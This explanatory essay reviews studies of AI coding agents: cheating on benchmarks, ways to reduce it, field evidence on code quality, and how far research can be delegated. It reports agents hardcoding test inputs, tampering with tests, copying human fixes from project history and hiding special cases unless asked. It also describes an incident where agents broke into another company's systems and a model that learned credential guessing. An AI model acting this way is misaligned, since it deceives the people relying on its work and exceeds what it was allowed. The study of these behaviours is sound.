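These percentages are shares of the tasks each model passed. A task counts if even one of several passing attempts was a violation, so 73% isn't the share of Fable 5's passing attempts that were violations. Most violations involved finding the human solution in the project's stored history. The rise and fall may partly reflect how much of that history each model could reach, because Luo and colleagues used existing records and didn't equalize access. For this reason, they decline to attribute the drop to better alignment. A model that stops cheating on a task may also fail it, which removes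 the task from the comparison. This explains little of Anthropic's drop, since Fable 5 had violations on 67% of the 36 tasks that both it and Fable 5.1 passed.

The audit is moderately reliable. Two of the researchers labeled 39 attempts separately and agreed on 31. The automatic labels matched all 31, but these were presumably the easier cases.

Luo and colleagues then closed the shortcuts on three tasks and had agents try again. On one task, a fix to the automation tool Ansible, Opus 4.7 had copied the solution from the project's history. It solved the task legitimately without access to that history, so cheating on a task doesn't always mean that a model can't solve it. Another task was to describe a robot in a standard format, and three models had fetched an existing description. With the network blocked, only Fable 5 succeeded, in one of three attempts.

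### Which shortcuts pay during training

*The Verification Horizon*, the Qwen Team's study of rewards for coding agents, contains a more detailed taxonomy. The team reviewed a model's attempts at its training tasks and recorded seven kinds of suspicious behavior. Five depend on weaknesses in the task's environment. In the other two, the agent looks for an existing answer. The model passed on 60.0% of all attempts.

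| Behavior | Share of attempts | Pass rate |
|---|---|---|
| Searching the project's history | 21.1% | 56.6% |
| Tampering with expected test results | 3.7% | 47.3% |
| Tampering with the software that runs the tests | 8.3% | 41.5% |
| Overfitting to visible tests | 30.0% | 51.6% |
| Shaping the patch around the evaluator | 8.8% | 56.4% |
| Retrieving a ready-made solution | 4.3% | 72.3% |
| Looking up the fix elsewhere | 7.0% | 61.7% |

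Overfitting was the most common behavior, but attempts that overfit passed less often than average. The team had already removed later changes from the project histories, which made some shortcuts less useful. Agents may also have turned to shortcuts mainly on tasks they were failing. Only the two ways of finding an existing answer were associated with a higher pass rate, so a reward for passing tests would tend to strengthen those two.

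In a further experiment, the Qwen Team added a monitor that examined every command and file access during training and penalized suspicious ones. The team regularly updated the monitor's list of patterns as the model found new shortcuts. Averaged over three versions of SWE-bench, passes that used a detected shortcut fell from 28.57% of attempts to 0.56%, while passes without one rose from 40.22% to 60.53%. The total pass rate therefore fell from about 69% to 61%, and a developer who looked only at that total would have concluded that the monitor made the model worse. However, the team used the same monitor to penalize shortcuts and to count them, so the 0.56% leaves out any it missed.

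### What cheating says about the agent

People explain this behavior in three ways. The first explanation, from *We need to RL less*, an August 2026 post about reinforcement learning, is that for such models completing a task means "doing whatever they think will get a good score from the grader". The second is that agents understand what the user wants and disregard it. The third is that agents cheat mainly in response to impossible or unclear tasks.

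The idea that agents simply pursue the score fits the argument from training rewards. There is also direct evidence that training can teach cheating. In the Qwen Team's run without a monitor, clean passes fell sharply late in training while the ordinary pass rate could stay high. Anthropic reports that some of Mythos 5.1's training environments accidentally rewarded guessing passwords and other credentials, and that the model began doing so in environments that hadn't rewarded it.

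Difficulty alone usually didn't make the agents in EvilGenie cheat on contest problems, though an agent that cared only about the score would have cheated whenever it was stuck. On the problems with sound tests, GPT-5 submitted about 31 honest but wrong solutions and hardcoded the answers only once, although the test files were in its folder. Gomez (2026), in *Can escalation channels redirect reward hacking toward defect disclosure?*, also found almost no cheating on problems with sound tests.

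Faulty tests made cheating far more common, as the third explanation predicts. Instructions also had a large effect. With a loose prompt, GPT-5 cheated on 92% of the conflicting LiveCodeBench tasks in ImpossibleBench. A prompt that told it to stop and explain any flawed test cut this to 1%. When the tests contradict the specification, a user who asks for code that satisfies both has asked for something impossible, and the agent has to guess which matters more. Conflicting requests can't fully explain the cheating, because GPT-5 and o3 still cheated more than 85% of the time when the prompt didn't ask them to pass the tests.

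The SWE-bench Pro audit is harder to reconcile with the third explanation. OpenAI judged about 30% of that benchmark's public tasks to be broken, too few to easily explain violations on 73% of the compared tasks. Opus 4.7 copied the Ansible fix even though it could solve the task itself. Some agents evidently copy a finished answer when they can find one in the repository, whether or not the task is fair.

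Ghosh's experiments come closest to showing what agents know when they cheat. After each of the 55 cheats that Ghosh examined, the model was asked for a final report, and it disclosed the special case every time. One model wrote that the code passed "only because I hard-coded one test input". When no report was requested, Sonnet 5.5 and Opus 5.5 mentioned the special case in none of their 52 cheats, though they mostly wrote no visible text. In 16 of the 55 cases, the special case was already in the first version of the code, before the agent had run any test, so those agents hadn't turned to cheating after repeated failures.

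Ghosh then added one sentence to Sonnet's instructions and repeated the same 60 one-off tasks:

| Added sentence | Cheats in 60 tasks |
|---|---|
| None | 22 |
| An AI reviewer will check the transcript for cheating | 8 |
| A person will review the work | 6 |
| "This session is recorded." | 6 |
| Do not special-case the tests | 1 |

The plain rule worked best, which suggests that part of the problem was uncertainty about what the user would accept. But the notice about recording contained no information about the tests or the user's wishes, and it still prevented 16 of the 22 cheats. If Sonnet had merely misunderstood the task, that notice probably wouldn't have helped. Sonnet apparently had some grasp that a reviewer would object. The experiment can't distinguish an agent that disregards the user's intent from one that pursues a score and expects a reviewer to lower it.

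Meek, Cox and colleagues (2026), in *Mitigating Reward Hacking in Realistic Scenarios Through Representation Engineering*, studied the internal activity of a smaller model, Qwen3.5-27B, on tasks from ImpossibleBench. They compared its activity in passages where it reasoned toward a hack with its activity in passages where it declined one. When they translated the difference into words, they got "trick" and "disguised" for hacking, and "confirm" and "correct" for declining. This suggests that the model represents a hack as a kind of deception, but the evidence is weak. The passages came from reasoning that discussed hacks openly, so the words may reflect the topic rather than the model's intent.

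The evidence favors a mixed explanation. Current agents can usually tell a special case from a solution, but many treat a passing test as what was requested unless the instructions say otherwise. Telling them what the tests are for helps, as the missing-knowledge view predicts, but that view doesn't explain why a recording notice helps nearly as much.

### Giving agents a way to report broken tests

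If an agent cheats because it has no acceptable alternative, giving it one should reduce cheating. Zhong and colleagues tried this in 2025 by letting agents end a task with a request for human help. On the conflicting SWE-bench tasks, GPT-5's cheating rate fell from 54% to 9% and o3's from 49% to 12%, but Claude Opus 4.1's rate changed much less.

Gomez tested the idea more thoroughly on EvilGenie's nine problems with faulty tests. These problems have correct solutions, but the tests may reject them. Agents received a tool for reporting a defect to an independent authority, a written policy against storing answers or changing tests, both, or neither. Each condition had 360 attempts, with eight models trying every problem five times.

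| What the agent received | Attempts with cheating |
|---|---|
| Neither | 23.6% |
| Reporting tool | 15.0% |
| Written policy | 9.7% |
| Both | 5.3% |

A single sentence against cheating, without the tool or the full policy, lowered the rate to only 16.9%. With both the tool and the full policy, six of the eight models stopped cheating completely. The remaining cases all came from two Gemini models, one of which cheated more often with only the tool or only the policy than with neither. The agents solved about as many problems with both (52.5%) as with neither (50.6%), so they weren't just reporting defects to avoid the work.

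The 23.6% overstates how often models in general cheat on such problems, because Gomez left out six models that rarely cheated. The count also includes every change to a test file, even when the agent's solution was correct. Of the 19 cheats that remained with both measures in place, 15 involved changed test files, and some of those agents may have been trying to fix a test that was wrong. The size of the effect elsewhere is uncertain, because Gomez used only nine problems and their starting cheating rates ranged from 2.5% to 77.5%.

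Still, the experiment shows that many agents that cheat can also notice and report the fault. Their reports identified a real defect 99.4% of the time. Noticing that a test contradicts the requirements, and reporting it before going further, is part of an engineer's judgment. In a 2026 OpenAI security test, agents didn't have the option to report a problem. According to Gomez's account, agents facing tasks that were impossible as configured looked for workarounds and ended up breaking into another company's live systems. OpenAI's review listed difficult tasks "without a safe exit" among the causes.

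### Why honest agents can still design badly

A low cheating rate shows that an agent usually passes tests legitimately, but not that it has chosen a good structure for its code. GPT-6 Astra had no violations in the SWE-bench Pro audit, and Opus 5.5 cheated on under 3% of Ghosh's impossible tasks. These models have the best records on cheating, yet both wrote heavily eroded programs at medium effort on SlopCodeBench, where agents can't tailor code to the hidden tests.

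Conversely, Fable 5 had the highest violation rate in the audit but scored between two senior engineers when it redesigned the document editor Proof. Taking an available answer on one task is weak evidence of how well a model can structure a system when it has to do the work. These comparisons use different benchmarks and harnesses, so they can't establish a correlation, but they show that neither following the rules nor designing well guarantees the other.

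Cheating can itself damage a design. A special case for a test stays in the code, where the next programmer has to work out why it is there, and the C compiler's built-in versions of system headers caused trouble of this kind. Stronger tests remove such code. In the delivery example, the shop could add a hidden test for a 2.2 kg parcel and another for the invoice of a 2.5 kg parcel:

| Version | Visible tests | 2.2 kg parcel | Invoice | Places to edit if the price per kilogram changes |
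|---|---|---|---|---|
| Special cases for two test weights | Pass | Fail | Fail | 4 |
| Rounds to the nearest kilogram | Pass | Fail | Fail | 2 |
| Rounds up, invoice forgotten | Pass | Pass | Fail | 2 |
| Rounds up in two separate copies | Pass | Pass | Pass | 2 |
| Rounds up in one shared function | Pass | Pass | Pass | 1 |

The cheat and the overfitted version fail the hidden test at 2.2 kg, and the narrow fix fails the invoice test. The remaining two versions behave identically, like patches A and B in the discount example, so no test of prices can distinguish them. A monitor like the Qwen Team's wouldn't help either. It checks where an agent got its information, and an honest agent could write either version.

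## What happens to real codebases when agents write the code

Benchmarks leave out much of what protects real projects, where people review changes, clean up code that gets in their way and turn down features that don't fit. But real projects also last longer and grow larger than SlopCodeBench's programs, so damage has more time to build up. Field studies can show the combined effect, although most measure structure only indirectly.

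### A company that doubled its pull requests

In June 2025, the chief technology officer of a mid-sized software company told its engineers to use AI to double their merged pull requests within a year. *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) followed 802 developers and 196,212 pull requests there from January 2024 to April 2026. The average active developer's pull requests more than doubled, from 21.2 a month to 44.3. By then the company labeled about 90% of its pull requests as written by AI.

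AI probably didn't cause all of the increase. The researchers compared the change in each developer's output after adopting AI tools with the change over the same months among colleagues whose AI use stayed the same. Their main estimate is that adopting the tools multiplied output by 1.46. Developers chose when to adopt them, so the exact figure is uncertain. Developers don't seem to have met the target by splitting their work into smaller pull requests, since the median pull request grew from 35 lines to 61.

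Human review did not keep up with the number of pull requests, which rose 3.1-fold while the number of reviewers rose only 1.5-fold. The share of pull requests that a person reviewed fell from 89% to 68%, and the share that received a written human comment fell from 39% to 21%. *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (2026) found a similar decline across 224 organizations that work on AI. By June 2026, reviewers there wrote 36% as many comments per thousand lines on AI-assisted pull requests as on pull requests in early 2024.

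The share of the company's pull requests that were reverts, which undo an earlier change, fell slightly, although thinner review should have let more faults through if agents' code had become much worse. In the two weeks after merging an AI-written pull request, its author was no more likely to open a bug fix in the same repository than a new feature.

### Why reverts miss structural damage

People usually revert a change because they quickly notice that it broke something. In the online shop, patch A puts the student discount in three places and works, so nobody reverts it. When the shop later raises the discount, a programmer edits all three places, and the company records the edit as an ordinary pull request. By the time anyone recognizes the poor structure, other code depends on it, so reverting the patch is no longer practical.

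The share of pull requests that are reverts can also fall while the number of reverts rises. He, Agarwal and colleagues estimate that, at April 2026 levels of AI use, reverts per developer had risen to 1.4 times their earlier level and all pull requests per developer to 1.8 times. The share of reverts would then be 1.4/1.8, or 78%, of its earlier level.

Bug fixes grew even faster, by 2.6 times, compared with 2.1 times for new features. Agents may have introduced more bugs, or developers may have had time to fix old ones. The researchers couldn't tell which, because they had no data from the company's bug tracker. They conclude that quality did not drop suddenly, but that their measures don't capture defects, outages or maintainability.

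One of their results does suggest that the state of the code matters. Adopting AI raised output by 44% in repositories dating from 2022 or later but by only 12% in older ones, and the smaller gain was not statistically significant. Old code may be harder for agents to change, but the newer repositories also use more modern technology, and the study can't separate the two effects.

### Far more code, slightly more releases

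Demirer, Musolff and Yang (2026), in *Writing Code vs. Shipping Code*, looked at what developers finish. They combined the public activity of more than 100,000 GitHub developers with Microsoft's records of AI use. They matched each developer who adopted a tool with a similarly active developer from the same week a year earlier, because many apparent non-users now use AI privately. The tools were autocomplete, agents that work alongside a developer, and agents that work alone. The combined effects of adopting all three were:

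| What the researchers counted | Output compared with no adoption |
|---|---|
| Lines of code | 17.3 times |
| Files changed | 3.9 times |
| Commits | 2.8 times |
| Pull requests | 2.5 times |
| Projects worked on | 1.5 times |
| Releases | 1.3 times |

So coding activity, measured in commits, rose by 180% and releases by only 30%. Demirer and colleagues attribute the gap mainly to work that people still do, such as reviewing changes and preparing releases. In their model, each stage combines the output X of the stage before it with human effort H. They estimate that the two substitute for each other poorly, with an elasticity of 0.25. If both inputs have equal weight and start at 1, the stage's output is

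Y = (½X⁻³ + ½H⁻³)^(−1/3).

If code (X) rises to 2.8 while human effort (H) stays at 1, Y rises to only 1.24, and even unlimited code would raise it to no more than 1.26. The equal weights are only for illustration, but the calculation shows that a shortage of human effort could produce a gap of this size even if all the code were well designed.

Other possible explanations are that agents write more lines to do the same job, or that developers start more experiments they never intend to release. Poor structure could also be a cause, since it would make each further change slower. The study can't isolate that effect because it measures quality only through signs such as app ratings and downloads. It also found more new apps in major marketplaces, but total use of new apps in their first three months had not risen. The extra apps may be poor, or users may not have found them.

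If structure is the problem, a project's initial gain in speed should fade as its code gets worse. Testing this requires following the same projects over time.

### Open-source projects that adopted Cursor

*Speed at the Cost of Quality* (He, Miller and colleagues, 2025) followed 806 open-source projects that had adopted the Cursor editor. The researchers dated each adoption by the first Cursor configuration file in the project's history. They compared the adopters with 1,380 projects that never visibly adopted Cursor but used the same programming languages and had similar patterns of activity before the adoptions. They used these projects and the adopters' own past to estimate how each adopter would have developed without Cursor.

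| Measure | Average change after adoption | Duration |
|---|---|---|
| Commits | +2.6% (not significant) | A gain in the first two months only |
| Lines added | +28.6% | A gain in the first two months only |
| Warnings from static analysis | +30.3% | Lasting |
| Cognitive complexity | +41.6% | Lasting |
| Share of duplicated lines | +7.0% (not significant) | No clear effect |

Cognitive complexity measures how hard code is to follow. The score is added up over the whole project, so it tends to rise as the project grows. In a second model, which tracks how size, speed and quality influence one another from month to month, adopting Cursor raised complexity by only about 9% and had no significant effect on warnings. There is reasonably good evidence that Cursor made code more complex for its size, but the estimated increase depends heavily on how one adjusts for growth.

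The second model also estimates how much complexity slows a project down. Its coefficient, on logarithmic scales, is −0.718, so doubling a project's complexity cuts the lines added in the next month by about 39% (2^(−0.718) ≈ 0.61). The paper reports 64.5%, apparently because the calculation left out the minus sign (2^0.718 ≈ 1.645). For the average rise in complexity of 41.6%, the drop is about 22%.

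That is too small to explain why the gain in speed disappeared, since adopting Cursor multiplied lines added by an estimated 2.8 in the same model. He, Miller and colleagues also think complexity can't be the whole explanation, and suspect that many developers tried Cursor, got frustrated and stopped using it. In months when developers were still editing their Cursor configuration, projects did add code faster. The fading speed is therefore weak evidence of structural decay. The data also end in August 2025, before the current generation of models.

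### Later studies of complexity

*AI IDEs or Autonomous Agents?* (Agarwal, He and Vasilescu, 2026) applied the same method to 518 projects that had started accepting pull requests from autonomous agents, mostly in spring and summer 2025. The two teams overlap, so this is not an independent replication. Complexity rose by 35% in projects that had shown no sign of AI-assisted editors and by 43% in projects that already used them.

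In the second group, commits and lines added did not rise significantly, so faster growth doesn't easily explain the extra complexity. But complexity in these projects was already unusually high two months before their first agent pull request. Something else may have been driving it up, such as the AI editors they were already using.

Denisov-Blanch, Agarwal and colleagues (2026), in *A Few Pages of Markdown*, reanalyzed these data to see whether written instructions for agents made a difference. They concentrated on the projects with no earlier AI editor:

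| After adopting agents | No AI instructions or settings in the repository | Some instructions or settings |
|---|---|---|
| Complexity | +53% | +27% |
| Warnings | +24% | +14% |
| Lines added | +48% | +69% |

The missing-knowledge view predicts this pattern. Projects with instructions added more code than those without, yet their complexity rose less, so the smaller rise isn't merely a result of using agents less. However, the two effects on complexity differ by only about 1.3 standard errors, so chance could account for the gap. The researchers also acknowledge that teams that write instructions may review more strictly or use better models. Complexity still rose significantly in projects with instructions.

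### Does the damage reach the architecture?

A project can have tangled functions and still keep its parts well separated. In *Mining Architectural Quality Under Agentic AI Adoption*, Larsen and Moghaddam (2026) looked for problems in how the parts relate. They compared 74 Java projects that had adopted coding agents with 77 similar ones that had not, from six months before adoption to six months after. Each month, a program counted four kinds of "architectural smell", or warning signs in how parts depend on one another. One is a cycle, in which two parts depend on each other, directly or through other parts. Another is a part that has grown far too large.

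Code volume grew 12.8% more in the adopting projects, while the number of smells rose by a statistically insignificant 1.1%. Smells per thousand lines therefore fell by 6.7%. The researchers warn against reading this as an improvement, because about the same number of smells was spread over more code.

This is the strongest field evidence against the claim that agents quickly ruin an architecture. Some harm is still possible, since the 95% confidence interval for the change in the number of smells runs from -8% to +11%. When the analysis failed, it was also mostly on the largest projects, where structure arguably matters most.

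The smell counts would also miss some of the faults described earlier. The shop's checkout page broke the team's rule by fetching customer records straight from storage, but this created no cycle. Patch A adds no new dependency. Larsen and Moghaddam note that they measured the structure of the dependencies, not whether the code still follows its designers' intentions.

People had also designed the projects in the Java study before agents arrived, so its results can't be applied to projects that agents build from the start. *Agentic Very Much! Adoption of Coding Agent in New GitHub Projects* (2026) found that a large proportion of the new projects it sampled were built almost entirely by agents. Those projects are closer to SlopCodeBench, where the agent has to build on its own early decisions.

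### Companies where AI writes most of the code

According to SmarterX's summary of *When AI builds itself* (2026), Anthropic reported that Claude was writing more than 80% of the code merged into the company's own software. That figure doesn't measure who chose the code's structure. An engineer who tells Claude which module should be responsible for a decision has made the architectural choice, even if Claude writes all the code.

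Anthropic also reported that its engineers produced about eight times as much code per day in the second quarter of 2026 as in 2024. But the amount of code is weak evidence of how well it is designed. In the study by Demirer and colleagues, the amount of code rose more than any other measure, while releases barely increased.

These figures don't include defects, maintenance or rewrites. *Characterizing the Quality Profile of AI-Generated C++ in Production* (Tran, Lewis and colleagues, 2026) has more detailed data on quality. The researchers work at Google and studied 3.52 million code changes at what they describe only as a large enterprise. AI's share of new code there rose from 29% in April 2025 to 69% in March 2026. The company's tools record where code comes from as developers write it, so the researchers didn't have to guess which code was AI-generated.

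For C++, they found:

- People reverted AI-written changes about 0.9 times as often as human ones.
- AI-written changes failed to build about 1.3 times as often.
- Reviewers raised 1.92 times as many objections that had to be resolved before merging. This comparison isn't adjusted for size, and the median AI-written change had 89 lines, compared with 33 for human ones.
- Over the year, the computing cost of functions written mostly by AI grew about 5% more than that of human-written functions, and their memory use grew about 8% more.

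The AI-written code was reverted less often but cost more to run, which is another reason to distrust revert rate as a measure of quality.

AI code received 15% more warnings in the study's "interface and coupling burden" category, but nearly 99% of these warnings concern header files, such as whether a file lists the right headers. They are mostly housekeeping issues, not architectural ones. A more relevant finding is that AI code contained about twice as many loops and called the standard library much less often. It did work locally that shared code could have done, which resembles the duplication that Zechner and others complain about.

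On the other hand, warnings about structural complexity were 8% less common in AI code, and the typical function was no more complex. The rise in complexity in open-source projects may therefore not occur at a company with strict review and automatic checks. But the studies use different measures and languages, so the contrast is only suggestive.

### What maintenance records and surveys add

Rahman, Begoug and Shihab (2026), in *Revisiting the Survival of Agent-Attributed Code*, also tracked how soon people change agents' code after merging it. They followed 854,139 lines in 215 repositories and ran 88 versions of the analysis, each using reasonable methodological choices. Code from agents working under a developer's supervision, mostly GitHub Copilot, tended to last longer than human code. The results for Devin, which works more independently, depended on the statistical method. In comparisons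 across repositories, 15 of 22 analyses found that people changed Devin's code sooner than human code when every line counted as independent evidence, but only three did when the analyses accounted for lines in the same repository often changing together.

Code may last because it is good, because nobody uses it, or because people are afraid to change it, so long survival is hard to interpret. *To What Extent Does Agent-generated Code Require Maintenance?* (2026) found that files created by agents received about half as many commits in their first month as files created by people. The same explanations could account for this difference.

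Knowing why code was changed would be more informative. Rahman and colleagues describe a study by Xia and Miller in which agent code received bug fixes at 1.49 times the rate of human code. When Rahman's team applied the study's design to their own data, the result depended on how they separated bug fixes from other changes. Simple keyword rules, a common way to do this, agreed poorly with human judgment.

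Surveys are weaker evidence. InfoQ's *Survey Finds AI-Generated Code Increases Debugging and Failure Rates* (2026) covers a survey on complex codebases that found agents had moved the main bottleneck from writing code to debugging, understanding and maintaining it. Undo, which sells AI-powered tools for finding the causes of bugs, commissioned the survey and benefits from that conclusion. An independent firm carried it out, and the finding fits the data on review. But respondents can only report that debugging takes a larger share of their time, which would be true even if the code were as good as before, because writing code now takes less time.

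*Level Up! AI-Driven Challenges and Adaptations to Code Review Practices* (2026) surveyed developers and found that 79% had used AI to understand pull requests or guide their review. Many reviewers therefore depend on AI for part of their understanding of the code. If that weakens their grasp of the whole design, Naur's argument implies that they will be worse at spotting changes that don't fit it, though the survey didn't test this.

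### Outcomes that would reveal decline

Three outcomes would show more directly whether a project's architecture is getting worse:

| Outcome | Sign of decline | What researchers have measured |
|---|---|---|
| Effort per later change | Similar changes take more time, edits or tokens each year | One controlled experiment, but no field study that compares similar changes |
| Faults across modules | A change in one part breaks another more often, or fixes have to touch more parts | Reverts, bug fixes and build failures, without tracing which parts were involved |
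| Rewrites | Teams replace parts of the system because they can no longer extend them | How soon lines change, but not whether poor structure was the reason |

In an experiment by Borg, Hewett and colleagues, developers extended code that others had written with AI assistance. According to He, Agarwal and colleagues, the experiment found no loss of maintainability. This is encouraging for code that a person writes with an assistant's help, but the experiment didn't test years of work by autonomous agents.

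Companies already have some of the data they would need, but raw totals can be misleading. At the company with the doubling target, monthly spending on Claude Code rose from $42 to $856 per developer between July 2025 and April 2026, while pull requests per developer rose only about 1.7 times. Claude Code spending per pull request therefore rose more than tenfold. Poor structure could have contributed, but developers were also switching from Cursor, handing more of their work to agents, and making larger changes.

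To separate these causes, a company could pick a kind of change it makes regularly, such as adding a payment method. It could record the time, tokens, files and later fixes each change requires, in code written mostly by agents and in comparable code written mostly by people. If these measures rose faster in the agents' code while the model and the type of request stayed the same, poor structure would be a likely cause.

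## How far research and engineering can be delegated

A company that had measured how much its agents' code adds to the cost of later changes could decide more carefully what to delegate. Giving a change to an agent pays if

S > R + L.

S is the time a person saves by not writing the change, R is the time someone spends reviewing it, and L is the extra time that later changes will take because of how the agent wrote this one. A team can see S and R within days. L builds up over months or years, so it is easy to leave out.

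Suppose a typical change to the online shop takes a programmer four hours. Instructing an agent to make it takes half an hour, so S is 3.5 hours. Review takes one hour. If the change is a script that someone will run once and delete, L is zero and delegation saves 2.5 hours.

### How small increases add up

In code that lasts, L can grow quickly. If each change makes the next one 2% more expensive, the fiftieth costs 1.02⁴⁹, or about 2.6, times as much as the first. In the shop, the first delegated change takes 1.5 hours of human time, including review. Fifty changes by hand would take 200 hours, assuming that the programmers keep the code as easy to change as it was at the start. The comparison for fifty delegated changes is:

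| Increase per change | Cost of the fiftieth change relative to the first | Human time for all fifty | Time saved |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 1.0 | 75 hours | 125 hours |
| 1% | 1.6 | 97 hours | 103 hours |
| 2% | 2.6 | 127 hours | 73 hours |
| 4% | 6.8 | 229 hours | −29 hours |

If each delegated change makes the next one take 2% longer, delegation has still saved time overall after fifty changes. But the fifty-first takes slightly more than four hours, which is longer than it would take without delegation, and by about the eighty-eighth the project has lost all the time it saved.

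Early changes add the most work because more changes follow them. At 2%, the first change adds a total of about 2.5 hours to the other 49, which cancels almost all the time saved by delegating it. The fortieth adds only about 0.7 hours to the last ten. A team with limited time for design review should therefore spend most of it on the early changes.

Nobody has measured the real rate over a long project. Pan and colleagues found that token use rose 3% when agents built on one or two of their own changes. That is roughly 2% per change, but the experiment was too short to show whether the increase compounds. People's changes can also make code harder to extend, so a fair estimate of L counts only the extra difficulty that an agent's changes add beyond what people's would.

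### What each view allows people to delegate

If agents achieve only local correctness, L is above zero for most changes to lasting code, and the tests won't reveal it. People could safely delegate prototypes, one-off scripts and small fixes inside a module whose boundaries an engineer has chosen. For anything larger, a person would have to read the code and check where each decision ended up. For the student discount, they would count how many places now calculate the price. Such reviews keep R high, so people have the least to gain from delegation if this view is right.

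If agents already have architectural judgment, L is no larger than for a good engineer. A company could then delegate whole systems and review only a sample of the code. Someone would still have to check that the requirements and tests describe what users need, because a well-designed program can solve the wrong problem.

On the missing-knowledge view, L depends on what the team has written down. Agents could take over the parts of the system with up-to-date decision records, while people kept the parts whose reasons only they know. A person would still have to check that the records are true and look for conflicts with decisions the agent couldn't have known about. Writing records also takes time. If a record takes two hours to write and saves 15 minutes on each later change, the team recovers that time after eight changes.

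A team that doesn't know which view is right can start by delegating short-lived code and small fixes inside well-documented modules, which is acceptable under all three views.

### Why research is harder to delegate

A programmer can write a test for the student discount before an agent starts work, but a researcher often has to choose a direction before any test exists. Suppose users complain that a chatbot gets worse during long conversations. The model may be losing track of earlier messages or repeating its own mistakes, or its training data may have included too few long conversations. Each explanation calls for a different experiment and a different measure of success. An agent can work on raising the measure once someone has picked it, but a higher score won't help users if the explanation behind it was wrong.

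As with the design decisions Parnas described, people have to commit to a choice long before they can find out whether it was good.

In *TasteVal*, Jaffe and Sherburn (2026) call this kind of skill "research taste" and divide it into picking interesting problems, designing experiments and interpreting the results. Their benchmark supplies the problem and tests the other two parts.

### How TasteVal works

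TasteVal has eight open-ended tasks in AI research, on topics such as choosing training data and making models resist adversarial prompts. Jaffe and Sherburn keep the tasks secret so that developers can't train on them, but they published one they didn't use. In that task, a researcher selects 500 million tokens of training text from about 5 billion tokens of raw web text in nine languages, full of menus, spam and cookie notices. A fixed program then trains a small model on the selection, and the score is how well the model predicts held-out text, averaged over the languages.

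Every language counts equally, but the pool holds 1.47 billion tokens of Mandarin and only 12 million of Zulu. In a sample first experiment, the researcher gives each language an equal share of unfiltered text, which requires repeating the Zulu text more than four times. The result is a baseline for later experiments. The researcher must then decide whether to test better filtering, fewer repetitions or a different balance of languages.

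The model under evaluation describes each experiment to a separate coding agent, always Claude Opus 4.8, which writes and runs all the experiment code and reports the results. A monitor checks each description to make sure it doesn't leave research decisions to the coding agent. Each attempt gets 40 hours of computing on a single H100, a chip used for training AI, and at most 120 hours in total.

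Jaffe and Sherburn recruited 24 experts who had recently worked at organizations such as OpenAI, Google DeepMind and the University of Oxford. The experts were paid to study the relevant literature for 4 to 16 hours before starting. At least two attempted each task with the same coding agent and budgets, but they couldn't use AI to design experiments or interpret results. The best attempt on each task became the expert baseline.

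A model's efficiency relative to that baseline is

M = (computing time the expert needed) / (computing time the model needed),

with both times measured at the final score of whichever did worse. If the expert finishes after 40 hours with a score that the model reached after 20, M is 2. If the model finishes after 40 hours with a score that the expert reached after 10, M is 0.25. Jaffe and Sherburn combine the attempts with a geometric mean, so a result of 2 and a result of 0.5 cancel out.

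This formula does not measure how far a model ends up above the expert, so Jaffe and Sherburn compare the newest models with Claude Opus 5 and convert the result using Opus 5's efficiency relative to the experts.

### Where models beat the experts

Claude Opus 5.5 had an efficiency of 2.3 (95% confidence interval 1.15 to 4.37), meaning it needed less than half the computing time of the best expert attempt to reach the same result. An attempt cost $282 on average, compared with $9,123 for an expert, including salary. Comparing the model's average over several runs with the best human attempt puts the model at a disadvantage. Opus 5.5 also refused one of the eight tasks, but leaving that task out for everyone hardly changed the result.

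The leading models' efficiency has doubled about every three months since December 2025. Their final scores have doubled only every 14.6 months, with no sign of acceleration. Much of the recent progress has therefore been in reaching good results sooner.

The transcripts also show a weakness in judgment. The strongest experts began by measuring how much results varied when they repeated the same experiment, and later ignored improvements smaller than that variation. Claude Fable 5.1 rarely repeated an experiment, which makes it easier to mistake random variation for a real improvement.

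To look for new ideas, Jaffe and Sherburn had a model classify 540 of the models' final submissions. Most followed a known recipe or combined known methods, some changed a method's structure, and none introduced a new component. None of the experts' submissions introduced one either. The tasks apparently reward skilled use of existing methods, so they can't show whether models or people are better at inventing new ones.

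TasteVal is good evidence that the best models can choose the next experiment well when someone has set the goal and feedback is quick. It doesn't test whether they can choose the question or, since an attempt lasts at most five days, keep a research program on course for months. The experiment code also doesn't have to be maintained afterwards. Under the delegation rule, these tasks are a favorable case because review takes little effort and there is little or no L.

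Jaffe and Sherburn tested how much the models depend on a clear score by hiding the scoring method on four tasks. Efficiency fell from 1.12 to 0.54 for Opus 5 and from 0.14 to 0.057 for Claude Opus 4.5. With so few tasks, neither drop was statistically significant. The experts had worked with the score visible, so hiding it might have lowered their results too.

### Evidence about choosing what to do

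Experts often disagree about which research questions are better, which makes it hard to write an answer key for a benchmark on choosing them. TASTE, a benchmark from Anthropic, consists of 92 pairs of AI safety research proposals, and the task is to pick the better proposal in each pair. Anthropic looked for pairs on which researchers agree, but estimates that researchers would match the benchmark's answers only 77% of the time. The answers also reflect expert preference, since nobody carried out the proposals to see which produced the more useful result.

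Another experiment at Anthropic compared Claude's choice of next step with the researcher's at difficult points in real research sessions. According to The Next Web's *Anthropic says Claude writes 80% of its own code*, Claude matched the researcher's judgment 51% of the time in November 2025 and 64% in April 2026. As in TasteVal, these choices came up in projects already under way.

In *We tried to automate Epoch*, Hong, Burnham and Bye (2026) tested models on work closer to ordinary research. They used tasks that Epoch AI's staff do regularly, including planning research projects, and graded the results by the standards they apply to people. Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra did best, with an average of 65%. That average also covers jobs like graphic design, so it doesn't show how good the research plans were.

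In practice, people still do most of the planning. Anthropic's *Agentic coding and persistent returns to expertise* (2026) analyzed about 400,000 sessions with its coding agent from October 2025 to April 2026. In a typical session, the person made most of the decisions about what to do, and Claude made most of the decisions about how to do it. People with more knowledge of the subject got more work out of Claude per instruction. The study describes how people chose to use the agent, so it doesn't show that Claude would have planned badly.

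### What AI companies report about their own research

Anthropic estimates that Claude led 26% of the company's AI research and development in August 2026, up from less than 1% in February. Google DeepMind reported in October that about 88% of its code changes still needed a person to steer or contribute, according to Decrypt's *Google Says AI Isn't Building Itself Yet* (2026). The two companies counted different things, so comparing Anthropic's 26% with the remaining roughly 12% at Google DeepMind doesn't show that Anthropic delegates about twice as much.

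Anthropic published its estimate in *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs*, and the Chinese news site IT之家 describes the method in *Anthropic：Claude已主导26%内部AI研发工作* (2026). Anthropic collected about 15,000 research and development tasks from its July work records, internal messages and documents. It sorted them into a tree of 542 categories, 378 of them at the most detailed level. Claude then investigated how staff did each kind of task and how much AI contributed, and a separate copy of Claude rated the level of automation. AI counts as leading a task if it can do most of the work from a high-level instruction while people only supervise. None of the work reached the top level, at which AI needs no human involvement.

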